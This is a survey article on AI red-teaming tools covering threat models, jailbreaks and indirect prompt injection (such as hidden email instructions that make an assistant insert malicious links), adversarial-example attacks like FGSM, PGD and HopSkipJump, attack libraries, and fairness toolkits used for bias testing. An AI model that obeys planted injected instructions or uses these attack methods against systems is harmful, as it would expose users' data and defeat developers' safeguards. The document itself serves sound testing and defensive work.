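# AI red-teaming tools: adversarial input generators, monitoring tools and repurposed fairness toolkits

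## What an AI red-teaming tool consists of

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, with permission, to find out how it fails. The system under attack, called the target, may be a program that labels images, a chatbot, or an agent, meaning an AI system that acts over many steps through tools such as email, browsers or code. The *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms describes a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the system's developers. "Flaws" is a broad term that includes a chatbot leaking a customer's address and an image generator drawing nearly every boss as a man.

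The term "red teaming" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American planners kept the colors in their Cold War exercises, where red stood for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency adopted the idea to test the security of classified computer systems. AI developers use the term without an agreed meaning. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six exercises, most of them run by companies, and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as a way of questioning a whole plan, including whether to build something at all, and that AI developers have reduced it to a search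 for flaws in finished models. Their account of the history is fair, but most of the software serves the narrower activity.

The closest practice to AI red teaming in computer security is penetration testing. NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes assessors trying to circumvent or defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. NIST's *red team exercise* entry is wider and covers a simulated attempt to compromise an organization's missions or business processes. AI red teaming differs from both mainly in what counts as a failure. A penetration tester who gets past a login has clearly succeeded and can usually do it again. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of work at Microsoft, explains that harmful answers from a language model are less clear-cut, because the same prompt may not produce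 the answer a second time, testers have little insight into why it appeared, and people can disagree about whether it is harmful. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) adds that AI systems often contain bugs that nobody can patch, which changes the priorities for disclosure and mitigation. AI red teaming still overlaps with penetration testing. In one of the Microsoft operations, the weakness was an outdated video-processing component, which an update fixed.

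A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method, which makes it easy to compare many models. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that safety benchmarks can measure only harms that have already been defined, whereas a red team can look for new ones in the setting where the system will be used. Their team, for example, connected a language model to speech software to test whether it could run a telephone-style scam. Red teaming takes much more human effort than benchmarking. *Reality Check* (2025) also distinguishes red teaming from static benchmarks by its ability to simulate real-world use. The distinction is less clear in software, because a tool that sends a stored list of attacks to every target works much like a benchmark.

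### Threat models and access

A red-teaming exercise starts from a threat model, a statement of who attacks, with what access, to cause what harm. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives two examples. In one, a company's AI assistant can read and send email and see private data, and attackers who know something about the system plant hidden instructions that make it send them the data. In the other, a user with no legal training asks a general chatbot for legal advice, relies on its false answer in court and faces a fine. Bullwinkel and colleagues also include users who mean no harm in their threat models, and think it is probably worse when harmful content reaches such a user than when an attacker has worked to extract it. To test an image generator for gender bias, they acted as an average user and wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without stating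 a gender. They repeated each prompt 50 times and labeled the people in the pictures by hand.

The threat model determines what counts as a success, and therefore what any later number means. It also limits the choice of tool. CSET argues that every tool has a threat model built into it, through the formats it supports, the data it comes with and how much it automates. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to test its vault. If the bank gives them lockpicks, it will learn about the locks but very little about whether someone could persuade an employee to open the door.

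Access comes in two basic forms. With white-box access, testers have the target's weights (the numbers set during training) and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy of attacks, instead define these terms by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a "gray-box" attacker is somewhere in between. The taxonomy treats black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as a test against the worst case. What testers can learn also depends on which version of the target they receive. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming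 for AI Models and Systems*, describe a range from early models without safety measures to the released product. Early versions help developers see what a model can do, but they do not represent the safety of what the public will use.

Two common attacks on language models are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text, often hidden in a document or web page, that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues attribute prompt injection to applications joining untrusted text to the developer's instructions in a single prompt. An injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives through something else that the attacker controls. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a scammer who emails hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant summarizes the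 inbox, so that the summary contains a malicious link. The user is the victim in that case, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker. A tool that tests for one kind of attack may reveal nothing about the other.

### The parts

Most red-teaming tools have four parts: a connection to the target, a source of attacks, a scorer and a log. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists an attack model, a target model and a judge model, which is the same scheme without the log. Tools use different terms for these parts, sometimes confusingly. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) call the target a "generator" because it generates text, but many other writers would use that word for the program that produces the attacks.

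The connection passes inputs to the target and collects the outputs, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). It also handles routine tasks such as retrying after a network error and resending the earlier part of a conversation. Some connections reach the model indirectly, which tests for indirect injection require. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes connections that can send an email or add text to a website which an AI system may later read.

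Attacks can come from a stored list, or from a routine that rewrites a plain request by translating it, encoding it or placing it in a fictional scene. They can also come from a person, or from a second language model that uses the target's answers to write the next attempt. Ahmad and colleagues describe a mixed approach, in which people write the first prompts by hand and a program generates more from them.

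The scorer decides whether an attack succeeded. The simplest scorers search the answer for telltale words, which is quick but misses anything their developers didn't anticipate. Others use a trained classifier, a language model with written criteria, or a human reader. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources. Of these, 18 could test a target directly, and five could only assist, for instance by writing prompts. More than half of the evaluation tools had AI scorers, but none had explicit infrastructure for human scoring. This gap is notable because, in the experience of Bullwinkel and colleagues, language models score simple matters such as hate speech well but are less reliable in specialized fields like medicine and cybersecurity, where the team has turned to human experts.

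The log records the inputs, the outputs and the settings that produced them. How thoroughly a later reader can check a result depends on how detailed the log is. PyRIT, for example, stores each request both as the tester wrote it and as the tool altered it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reran published experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyze.

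### A worked run

In an invented example, a shop asks a tester to attack its customer-service chatbot before it goes on the shop's website. The threat model is a customer who has access only to the chat window and wants money or information that the shop's rules forbid. The tester writes 100 base requests, each a plain statement of one attack goal. Fifty ask for a discount or refund outside the rules, and fifty ask for another customer's personal details. The tester then chooses one attack method, which recasts each request as a scene in a play, and the tool sends each recast request once.

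A language model acts as the scorer. For each goal it receives the base request, the chatbot's answer and a written rule about what counts as a success. The tester has to settle the awkward cases in that rule beforehand, for instance whether a discount code that does not work should count. The run adds 100 lines to the log. Here is one of them, with the two long texts cut:

`{"run": 1, "goal": 63, "request": "another customer's address", "attack": "play-scene", "try": 1, "target": "shop-bot 4.1", "temperature": 0.7, "sent": "...", "received": "...", "scorer": "rule-2", "success": true}`

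The scorer marks 12 of the 100 answers as successes, so the attack success rate, or ASR, is 12%. The ASR is the share of attack goals that the scorer counts as achieved. In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, P is a base request, τ is the attack that rewrites it, L is the target, and J is the scorer, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. For n requests with one try at each,

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ).

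As they point out, the name is misleading, because the rate counts goals, not attacks. If the tool had sent each request ten times and counted a goal as achieved when any try worked, it would have made 1,000 attempts, but the denominator would still be 100.

The 12 records are probably more useful to the shop than the rate. If someone reads them and confirms the failures, they prove that these failures can happen, and developers can start work on them. If 11 of the records concern discounts and one gives away an address, the same run gives a rate of 22% for the first harm and 2% for the second, and the shop may well worry more about the disclosed address.

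The 12% figure is a rough estimate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. It considers alternatives such as the Wilson interval, a formula designed for yes/no outcomes. For 12 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval is about 7% to 20%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested such methods on yes/no scores. With 15 items, the standard textbook interval (the t-interval) contained the true value only 72% of the time at a nominal 95% level, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval. With 100 items, the figures were 91% and 95%. The difference is starkest when none of 100 attacks succeeds. The t-interval then has zero width, which implies that the true rate is exactly 0%, while the Wilson interval still extends to almost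 4%. Both formulas assume that the 100 requests are a random sample of what attackers will ask for, so neither can correct for a poor choice of requests, such as a set the tester made up.

The rate also doesn't show how the chatbot would hold up against someone who keeps trying. Chouldechova and colleagues note that if a request has probability p of succeeding on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If each of the 100 requests has a 12% chance per try, ten tries at each would be expected to achieve about 72 of the goals. If instead 12 requests always work and the other 88 never do, ten tries achieve the same 12 goals as one. You can't distinguish these two chatbots from a single pass.

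The tester also cannot yet credit the attack method with all 12 successes, because some of the base requests might have succeeded unaltered. A second run with the unaltered requests would check this. If 10 of them succeeded, the play scene added little. The 12% rate also covers only one method against one version of the chatbot, and the scorer may have marked some responses wrongly. Even a rate of zero would not have shown that the chatbot was safe, because an attacker could use a different method.

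### Input generators, monitoring tools and fairness toolkits

Three families of software supply some or all of these parts. An adversarial input generator produces inputs meant to make the target fail, so it supplies the attacks. A monitoring tool records or classifies what a deployed AI system receives and does, so it supplies a log and often a scorer, but no attacks. If it can also block an input or output, practitioners call it a guardrail. A fairness toolkit is a library that measures, and often tries to reduce, differences in how a model treats groups of people. A red team can use it as a scorer when the harm shows up only across many outputs, as in the test with the secretary and the boss.

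Although these tools have similar parts, CSET found few established standards and concluded that no tool suits every purpose. It is unclear whether most practitioners share even part of a standard stack of tools, interfaces and record formats, and what stands in the way of one. It is also unclear whether red teaming is becoming a product that an organization can buy and run, or remains a set of capabilities that depends on the people who choose the threat model and read the log.

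## Attack libraries for image and text classifiers, 2014–2021

Researchers wrote the first widely shared attack tools for classifiers, models that assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. An image classifier might label a photograph "panda" or "gibbon", and a text classifier might label a film review positive or negative. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. The change is often too small for a person to notice.

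### The fast gradient sign method

The first method for finding adversarial examples in neural networks was a slow optimization. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a much faster one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. FGSM leaves the weights alone and changes the input to raise the loss:

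x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input and x' is the altered one. The gradient ∇L has one entry for each feature of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. Each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so each feature moves by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that raises the classifier's loss.

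A hypothetical classifier with three features computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and outputs "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. The input (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) scores 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the classifier correctly outputs "A". The loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker lowers x₁ and x₃ and raises x₂, and sign(∇L) is (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.1, the altered input is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). It scores 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the output changes to "B".

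No feature moved by more than 0.1, but the score fell by 0.6 because all three changes pushed it the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general rule that with n features and weights of average size m, the score shifts by εmn. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, would shift a linear score by about 1,000 times the average weight size. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

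Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs because they behave in a nearly linear way. They tested FGSM on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to 0.25 (ε) on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read the digits after this change, but one neural network got 89.4% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later reported that networks were less linear in the direction of the FGSM change than in random directions, which contradicts the basic assumption of the linearity explanation.

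### Repeated steps

One step is enough for the three-feature classifier, because the direction that hurts it is the same everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, so a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the main test of robustness, takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

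xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇L))

The projection Π moves any feature that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, a feature that starts at 0.6 and is being lowered goes to 0.56, then 0.52, then 0.50, because 0.48 would be outside the limit. Testers usually begin from a random point within the limit and may repeat the attack from several random points.

PGD's extra steps made it a stronger attack than FGSM. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples to make it more resistant, then tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It labeled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20 steps. A tester who had only FGSM would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by at least ten percentage points. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000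 random points around each of several images, and it reached very similar losses every time. They took this as evidence that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, but accepted that rare, worse inputs might exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defenses.

### Attacks without gradients

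FGSM and PGD need white-box access. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, presented a black-box attack that needs only the label the target returns. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as the original mixed with heavy noise, and brings it closer to the original in rounds:

1. A binary search between the wrong image and the original finds the boundary where the label changes.
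2. The attack sends about 100 slightly different copies of the boundary image (more in later rounds) and notes which ones the classifier gets wrong. Averaging these results gives an estimate of the gradient's direction.
3. The attack steps in that direction, halving the step until the classifier gets the new image wrong. The next round begins there.

Against one CIFAR-10 network, the median distance between the altered image and the original was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. A distance of 0.56 means an average change of fewer than 3 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. Boundary Attack, an earlier label-only method, had a median distance of 2.78 after 1,000 queries. Google's image-labeling service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so 1,000 queries would have taken less than a minute. Forcing a particular wrong label was much harder. On ImageNet,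 a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the median distance for such attacks was 72 after 1,000 queries and 11 after 20,000.

An attacker can also avoid using the target's gradients by building the attack on a different model, though it may not transfer. Mądry and colleagues measured this with their resistant CIFAR-10 network. Seven steps of PGD computed on the network itself cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. Accuracy fell only to 64.2% when the attack was computed on a separately trained copy, and to 86.0% when it was computed on a copy trained only on ordinary images. A tester who ran only the attack from that last copy would have thought the network almost immune. On MNIST, they also transferred an attack from a network with a different design. The target's accuracy was 98.8% on unaltered digits, 96.4% under the transferred attack and 93.2% when PGD used the target's own gradients.

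Resistant training explains part of this, since Mądry and colleagues found that it makes attacks harder to transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen more transfer to an ordinary network. That network got 40.9% of digits wrong when the attack came from a resistant version of it, and 89.4% wrong when the attack used its own gradients. Mądry and colleagues used only convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to the others, arrived in 2020, so these figures don't show how well attacks transfer between the two designs.

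### What the libraries packaged

At first, each research group wrote its own attack code. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that this made results impossible to compare, because high accuracy under attack could mean either a robust model or a badly written attack. CleverHans provided reference versions of FGSM, PGD and other attacks, along with code for training on adversarial examples. It ran on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Users had to fit the model to a small interface, prepare the test data and choose the settings. Papernot and colleagues were too optimistic in thinking the library would assure researchers that a high score meant a robust model, since the same PGD code can give 50.0% or 45.8% accuracy depending on the number of steps. Their reporting rules dealt with this problem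 better by asking researchers to state the library's version and every attack setting. They also promised a new major version number whenever a bug fix changed benchmark results.

*Foolbox* (2017) describes a library that worked with most popular machine-learning software, including PyTorch, TensorFlow and MXNet, so users rarely had to rebuild a model to attack it. The user supplied the model and images, then chose what counted as success and how to measure the size of a change to an image. Success could mean that the model gave a particular wrong label, or that the correct label dropped out of its top five.

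IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) could attack and defend more than neural networks. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) also lists decision trees, random forests and support vector machines. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, a later release announcement from IBM Research, explains that companies often keep their data in tables and wanted to test these kinds of models with the same methods. Besides altering inputs, ART could be used to tamper with a model during development, copy a model through its answers, or infer what was in its training data, according to *AI security testing*, a guide from the software-security nonprofit OWASP.

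Text attacks needed a different approach from image attacks because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small numerical amounts. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) divided an attack into four parts: a goal, such as changing the label; a transformation that proposes edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym; constraints that rule out unacceptable edits; and a search method that decides which edits to try. They rebuilt 16 published attacks from these parts, which users could recombine. The library accepted models from any deep-learning software and took test data as pairs of inputs and correct outputs, according to a companion paper also called *TextAttack* (2020).

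Microsoft released Counterfit in May 2021. It came out of the company's own red-team work, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems* (2021), and it logged what happened in each attack. Counterfit contained little new attack research. It put ART and TextAttack, which Microsoft acknowledged building on, behind one set of commands. The user defined a target and picked an attack by name. The sample code in Microsoft's *Counterfit* documentation loads a credit-fraud model and runs HopSkipJump against it in a few lines. The user still had to match the attack to the data, since HopSkipJump works on images and tables but not on film reviews. Of the five libraries, Counterfit is the closest to the later red-teaming tools, because it was made for people who test systems rather than those who study attacks.

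### Labels, gradients and the limit on change

These libraries could score an attack by comparing the classifier's label with the correct one. If the correct label is "7" and the classifier outputs "1", the attack has worked, and nobody needs to judge the output. This method requires a fixed set of labels and a known correct one.

Most early attacks also required a differentiable model, one whose output changes smoothly enough for gradients to be useful. A decision tree's output jumps between values, so testers need an attack such as HopSkipJump, which works without access to the model's gradients.

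The third assumption was a numerical limit on how much an attacker could change an input. The limit is a proxy for whether a person would still give the altered input its original label. Without one, an attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog and claim success. A limit that is too loose causes the same problem. Mądry and colleagues criticized an earlier result of 70% accuracy on images whose pixels could change by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by just over 0.5 can turn any image a uniform gray, which a classifier could label correctly only by luck. Even a sensible limit only roughly represents real attacks. OWASP notes that the limit may be looser or absent when the attacker changes only one part of an image, and that an attacker whose image reaches the system through a low-resolution camera has little control over individual pixels.

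Image researchers could all use the same images, labels and attack limit, so they could agree on a common measure, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack. RobustBench ranks models by this measure. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a benchmark and public leaderboard for image classifiers. The score is an upper bound, since a stronger attack might lower it, but two models can still be compared if they faced the same attack under the same limit.

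Prompts have no natural equivalent of the limit on change. An altered photograph must resemble its original, but someone writing a jailbreak can start from a blank page. The number of changed words is also a poor guide to meaning, because adding "not" can reverse a request and a complete rewrite can preserve it. In the example of the shop's chatbot, a long play scene that extracts a customer's address is as serious a failure as a short one. Testers could cap the length of a prompt, but this would not show that the request was still the same. Accordingly, OWASP's test for altered inputs to classifiers sets a limit on change where one is relevant, while its test for prompt injection assesses how severe the resulting harm is and how likely the attack is. Later programs that use gradients to search for prompts kept the optimization without this limit.

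### Maintenance and present use

Owotogbe and colleagues examined 28 open-source robustness tools on January 21, 2026. They counted a tool as active if its main code had changed in the previous 180 days. Only five were active, including ART but none of the other libraries described here.

| Library | Main targets | Attacks | Last change | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | Neural networks, mostly for images | 18 | 2023 | Inactive |
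| Foolbox | Neural networks for images | 55 | 2024 | Inactive |
| ART | Neural networks and conventional models, many data types | 74 | 2025 | Active |
| TextAttack | Text models | 16 | 2025 | Inactive |
| Counterfit | Image, text and tabular models | 82 | 2025 | Inactive |

An inactive library may still run, but its users have to check that it works with current software. ART's developers have done some of this work for them. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, that release added support for newer versions of YOLO, a family of models that locate objects in images, and dropped support for MXNet and the first version of TensorFlow. ART's development has slowed too. In June 2026, pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page still listed a July 2025 release as the latest, though it also showed 27,716 downloads in 30 days. Automated systems account for some downloads of this kind, so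 the number of people using ART is lower.

ART is the safest choice of the five for a new test of an image, fraud-detection or other conventional model. Foolbox remains useful for image attacks and TextAttack for text classifiers. OWASP lists all three among its tools for "predictive AI", though its reviews date from 2024. CleverHans is probably most useful now for rerunning old experiments. It gained 972 GitHub stars, a rough sign of interest, in 2019 but only 221 in 2025. Counterfit is the weakest choice for new work. In March 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, listed no updates to it since October 2023. Owotogbe and colleagues recorded a later change, but the project did not stay active.

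The attacks have outlasted some of the software. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a framework from the company Dreadnode that offers classifier attacks alongside attacks on language models. Language-model systems also contain classifiers, often to filter what users type. OWASP treats testing such a filter with varied wording as essentially the same kind of test these libraries were built for.

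## Fairness toolkits and their reuse in red teaming, 2018–2026

Attack libraries test whether an attacker can cause a classifier to make mistakes. A classifier can also do harm without an attacker if its decisions favor one group over another. Starting in 2018, several teams released fairness toolkits to check for this bias in models that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a prison sentence.

*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) presented IBM's toolkit, with more than 71 metrics and nine algorithms for reducing bias. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, concentrated on auditing. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018, *Aequitas*) wanted policymakers as well as data scientists to use it, so they added a web version for people who don't write code. Fairlearn began at Microsoft in 2018 and became an independent project in 2021. It covers systems that hand out opportunities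 unequally and systems that work less well for some groups, such as image software that makes more errors on women with darker skin (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023, *Fairlearn*). Google's What-If Tool is more interactive and needs only black-box access to the model. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a screen on which the user edits one person's record, for instance by raising their age, and reruns the model to see whether the prediction changes.

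The basic input for all four is a table with a row for each person. The columns give the model's decision, the person's group and, for some metrics, the correct decision.

### Three measures of a gap

Suppose a lender's model accepts 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B. Demographic parity means accepting the same share of each group. The demographic parity difference is the gap between the two shares, 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. The disparate impact ratio is group B's share divided by group A's, 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. A model with demographic parity would have a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1.

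Aequitas users choose a reference group and a tolerance, τ, and the tool treats a ratio as fair if it lies between τ and 1/τ. With τ = 0.8, known as the 80% rule, the range is 0.8 to 1.25, so the lender's 0.75 fails. Failing this test is not a legal finding. Weerts and colleagues keep legal terms out of Fairlearn's documentation because fairness as they use the term is related to anti-discrimination law but distinct from it. The sample is also small, and combining the Wilson intervals for the two groups gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 28 percentage points for the difference in their rates.

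Equalized odds is a different standard. It requires the model to have the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate in every group. For the lender, a false negative is a rejected applicant who would have repaid, and a false positive is an accepted applicant who defaults. Suppose 60 of the applicants in group A would repay, and 40 of those in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
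| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Accepted, of those who would repay | 54 | 36 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Accepted, of those who would default | 6 | 9 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 15% |
| Accepted in total | 60 | 45 |

The model satisfies equalized odds exactly, but its disparate impact ratio is 0.75. If 60 people in each group would repay, and the lender accepted only people who would, the acceptance totals could be unchanged, but the false negative rates would be 0% and 25%. Checking equalized odds therefore requires knowing the correct decision for everyone, and a real lender rarely finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

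Bellamy and colleagues point out that no model can satisfy every definition of fairness at once and that the choice depends on the setting, so they supplied many metrics. When Saleiro and colleagues tried Aequitas on real projects before its release, both data scientists and policymakers complained that it had too many metrics and no guidance on which to use. The team responded with a decision tree. One of its main questions is whether the decision helps people or punishes them. Users should worry more about false negatives if it helps, as with housing assistance, and more about false positives if it punishes.

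### From a table of decisions to free text

A chatbot's answers don't come as a table of decisions, so the tester has to make one. They create pairs of prompts that differ only in a group attribute, use a scorer to turn each answer into a number, and then compute the metric. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *LangFair*, describe an open-source package from the health company CVS Health that automates these steps. The user supplies a model and a list of prompts. LangFair checks whether the prompts mention a group, creates the paired versions if they do, collects the answers and computes the metrics.

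The shop with the customer-service chatbot could use the same method. Suppose its staff paste notes into the chatbot, such as "He says the kettle arrived broken and wants his money back." The tester takes 100 of these notes and makes a second version of each with "she" and "her". The scorer marks each answer 1 if it offers a refund and 0 if it doesn't. If 60 of the "he" notes and 45 of the "she" notes get a refund, the difference is 0.15 and the ratio 0.75, just as for the lender. There are more steps where errors can occur than in the lender's test.

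The prompt pairs themselves can introduce errors. LangFair makes them by swapping words from its lists for gender and for race or ethnicity, or from lists that users add. Bouchard (2024) warns in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, the package's companion paper, that some attributes, such as age and disability, don't reduce to a list of words, and that terms vary between cultures and change over time. Gender swaps can also produce bad grammar, because "her" corresponds to "his" in some sentences and "him" in others, and the model may then be reacting to the grammar. Even a well-made pair can mislead if the answers ought to differ, as some medical advice does for men and women.

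The chatbot may also answer the same note differently on a second try. Bouchard collected at least 25 answers to each prompt for this sort of test, which helps, but the tester also needs to know how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. In one experiment, Bouchard sent five models 78 pairs of open-ended prompts such as "The man should work as ..." and "The woman should work as ...". The answers within a pair had an average similarity of only 0.51 to 0.57, where identical answers score 1. Bouchard concluded that the models responded systematically differently to the two groups. The similarity scores alone don't establish this, because a prompt that open will get varied answers even if the tester sends it twice unaltered. Comparing pairs of answers to identical prompts would give the missing baseline. The difference in sentiment between the two sets of answers was tiny, at most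 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. But sentiment would miss a model that suggested nursing to women and engineering to men, so the models may still have been biased.

The scorer adds its own errors. A refund is fairly easy to recognize, but for tone or offensiveness LangFair relies on trained classifiers. Bouchard notes that toxicity classifiers tend to raise more false alarms on text that mentions minority groups, which is the text being compared. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers about each of two groups are offensive, and the classifier catches them all. If it also flags 1% of the harmless answers about one group and 5% of those about the other, the measured rates will be about 3% and 7%, a gap caused entirely by the classifier. Similarity scores can also mislead, because "Then he drove his car to work" and "then she drove her car to work" count as different unless the tester masks the pronouns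 first.

Finally, the metric can miss differences within pairs. If 30 of 100 notes get a refund only in the "he" version and another 30 only in the "she" version, the demographic parity difference is zero, even though the pronoun may have decided 60 cases. LangFair's sentiment measure can miss such differences too, because it compares the overall distribution of scores for the two sets of answers. A tester with paired prompts should therefore also count the pairs whose results differ and compare that count with the baseline.

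### Averages and worst cases

Fairness toolkits and red teams also have different aims. If d(x) is the gap in score between the two versions of prompt x, the demographic parity difference is the absolute value of the average d(x) over all the prompts. This average is meaningful only if the prompts represent what users will send. A red team looks for the x with the largest gap and deliberately chooses unrepresentative prompts.

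Bouchard's toxicity tests show how much the choice of prompts matters. Five models, all since superseded, had to continue unfinished phrases from a public collection. One set of 1,000 phrases was mild, and the other contained phrases already known to draw toxic continuations. Each model gave about 25,000 answers per set, and a classifier marked the toxic ones:

| Model | Toxic answers, mild phrases | Toxic answers, challenging phrases |
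|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.1% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7% | 33.5% |

Results on the mild phrases don't even predict how the models rank on the challenging ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite looks safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the mild phrases, but it produced nearly twice as many toxic answers to the challenging ones. An average can also make real failures look negligible. GPT-4o's 0.3% is roughly 75 toxic answers, and a red team needs to find only one. Nobody adapted the challenging phrases to these particular models, so they aren't the worst case either.

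Bouchard concludes instead from these results that developers should test with the prompts their own application will receive. When the same five models summarized conversations, at most 0.2% of their answers were toxic. For a company that only wants summaries, this figure is more useful than 64.5%. Bouchard acknowledges that the method does not work for a public chatbot, where users may send unexpected or adversarial prompts, and recommends classifying the chatbot's answers as they arrive.

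Red teams still need averages, because some kinds of bias appear only in how often a model produces an output. Unlike a successful jailbreak, a single picture of a male boss is not a failure in itself, so Bullwinkel and colleagues ran their image prompts repeatedly. Even when a single answer is clearly offensive, the developer will want to know how often ordinary users would see something similar before deciding what to fix first.

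The two approaches work best in sequence. Testers first search for the prompts that produce the widest gaps, then measure each gap with fresh answers, because some gaps found in the search may be due to chance. Suppose the shop's chatbot has no bias and offers a refund half the time, whatever the pronoun. If a tester tries 1,000 pairs and collects ten answers to each version, chance alone would produce, on average, two or three pairs in which one version got at least seven more refunds than the other. Those pairs would look like strong evidence of bias, but most of the gaps would disappear on a second run.

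### Public exercises

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, quotes the US executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, which listed "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws that a red team should look for. The researchers conducted 26 interviews and observed three public red-teaming events. They found that testers mostly prompt a finished system and adapt to its answers. They object that public events let people evaluate systems without giving them a say in how developers build them, but they think the events teach participants how the models fail.

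Public participation can help with bias testing because people from different backgrounds may recognize stereotypes that a company's staff would miss, but the results are harder to interpret. According to *Red Teaming*, an online guide to the practice, a policy brief on the 2023 event at the DEF CON hacker conference noted that attendees often lacked the technical skills to develop strong attacks. The brief also called for a clear definition of the flaws they were meant to find. Without one, participants may disagree about whether an answer is a stereotype.

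The count of successful entries at such an event also can't serve as a fairness metric. If 200 of 1,000 entries showed a stereotype, the 20% would reflect participants' skill and persistence as much as the model's behavior. To estimate how common the bias is, organizers would have to turn the entries into paired prompts and run them many times, alongside prompts from ordinary use.

### How practitioners use the toolkits

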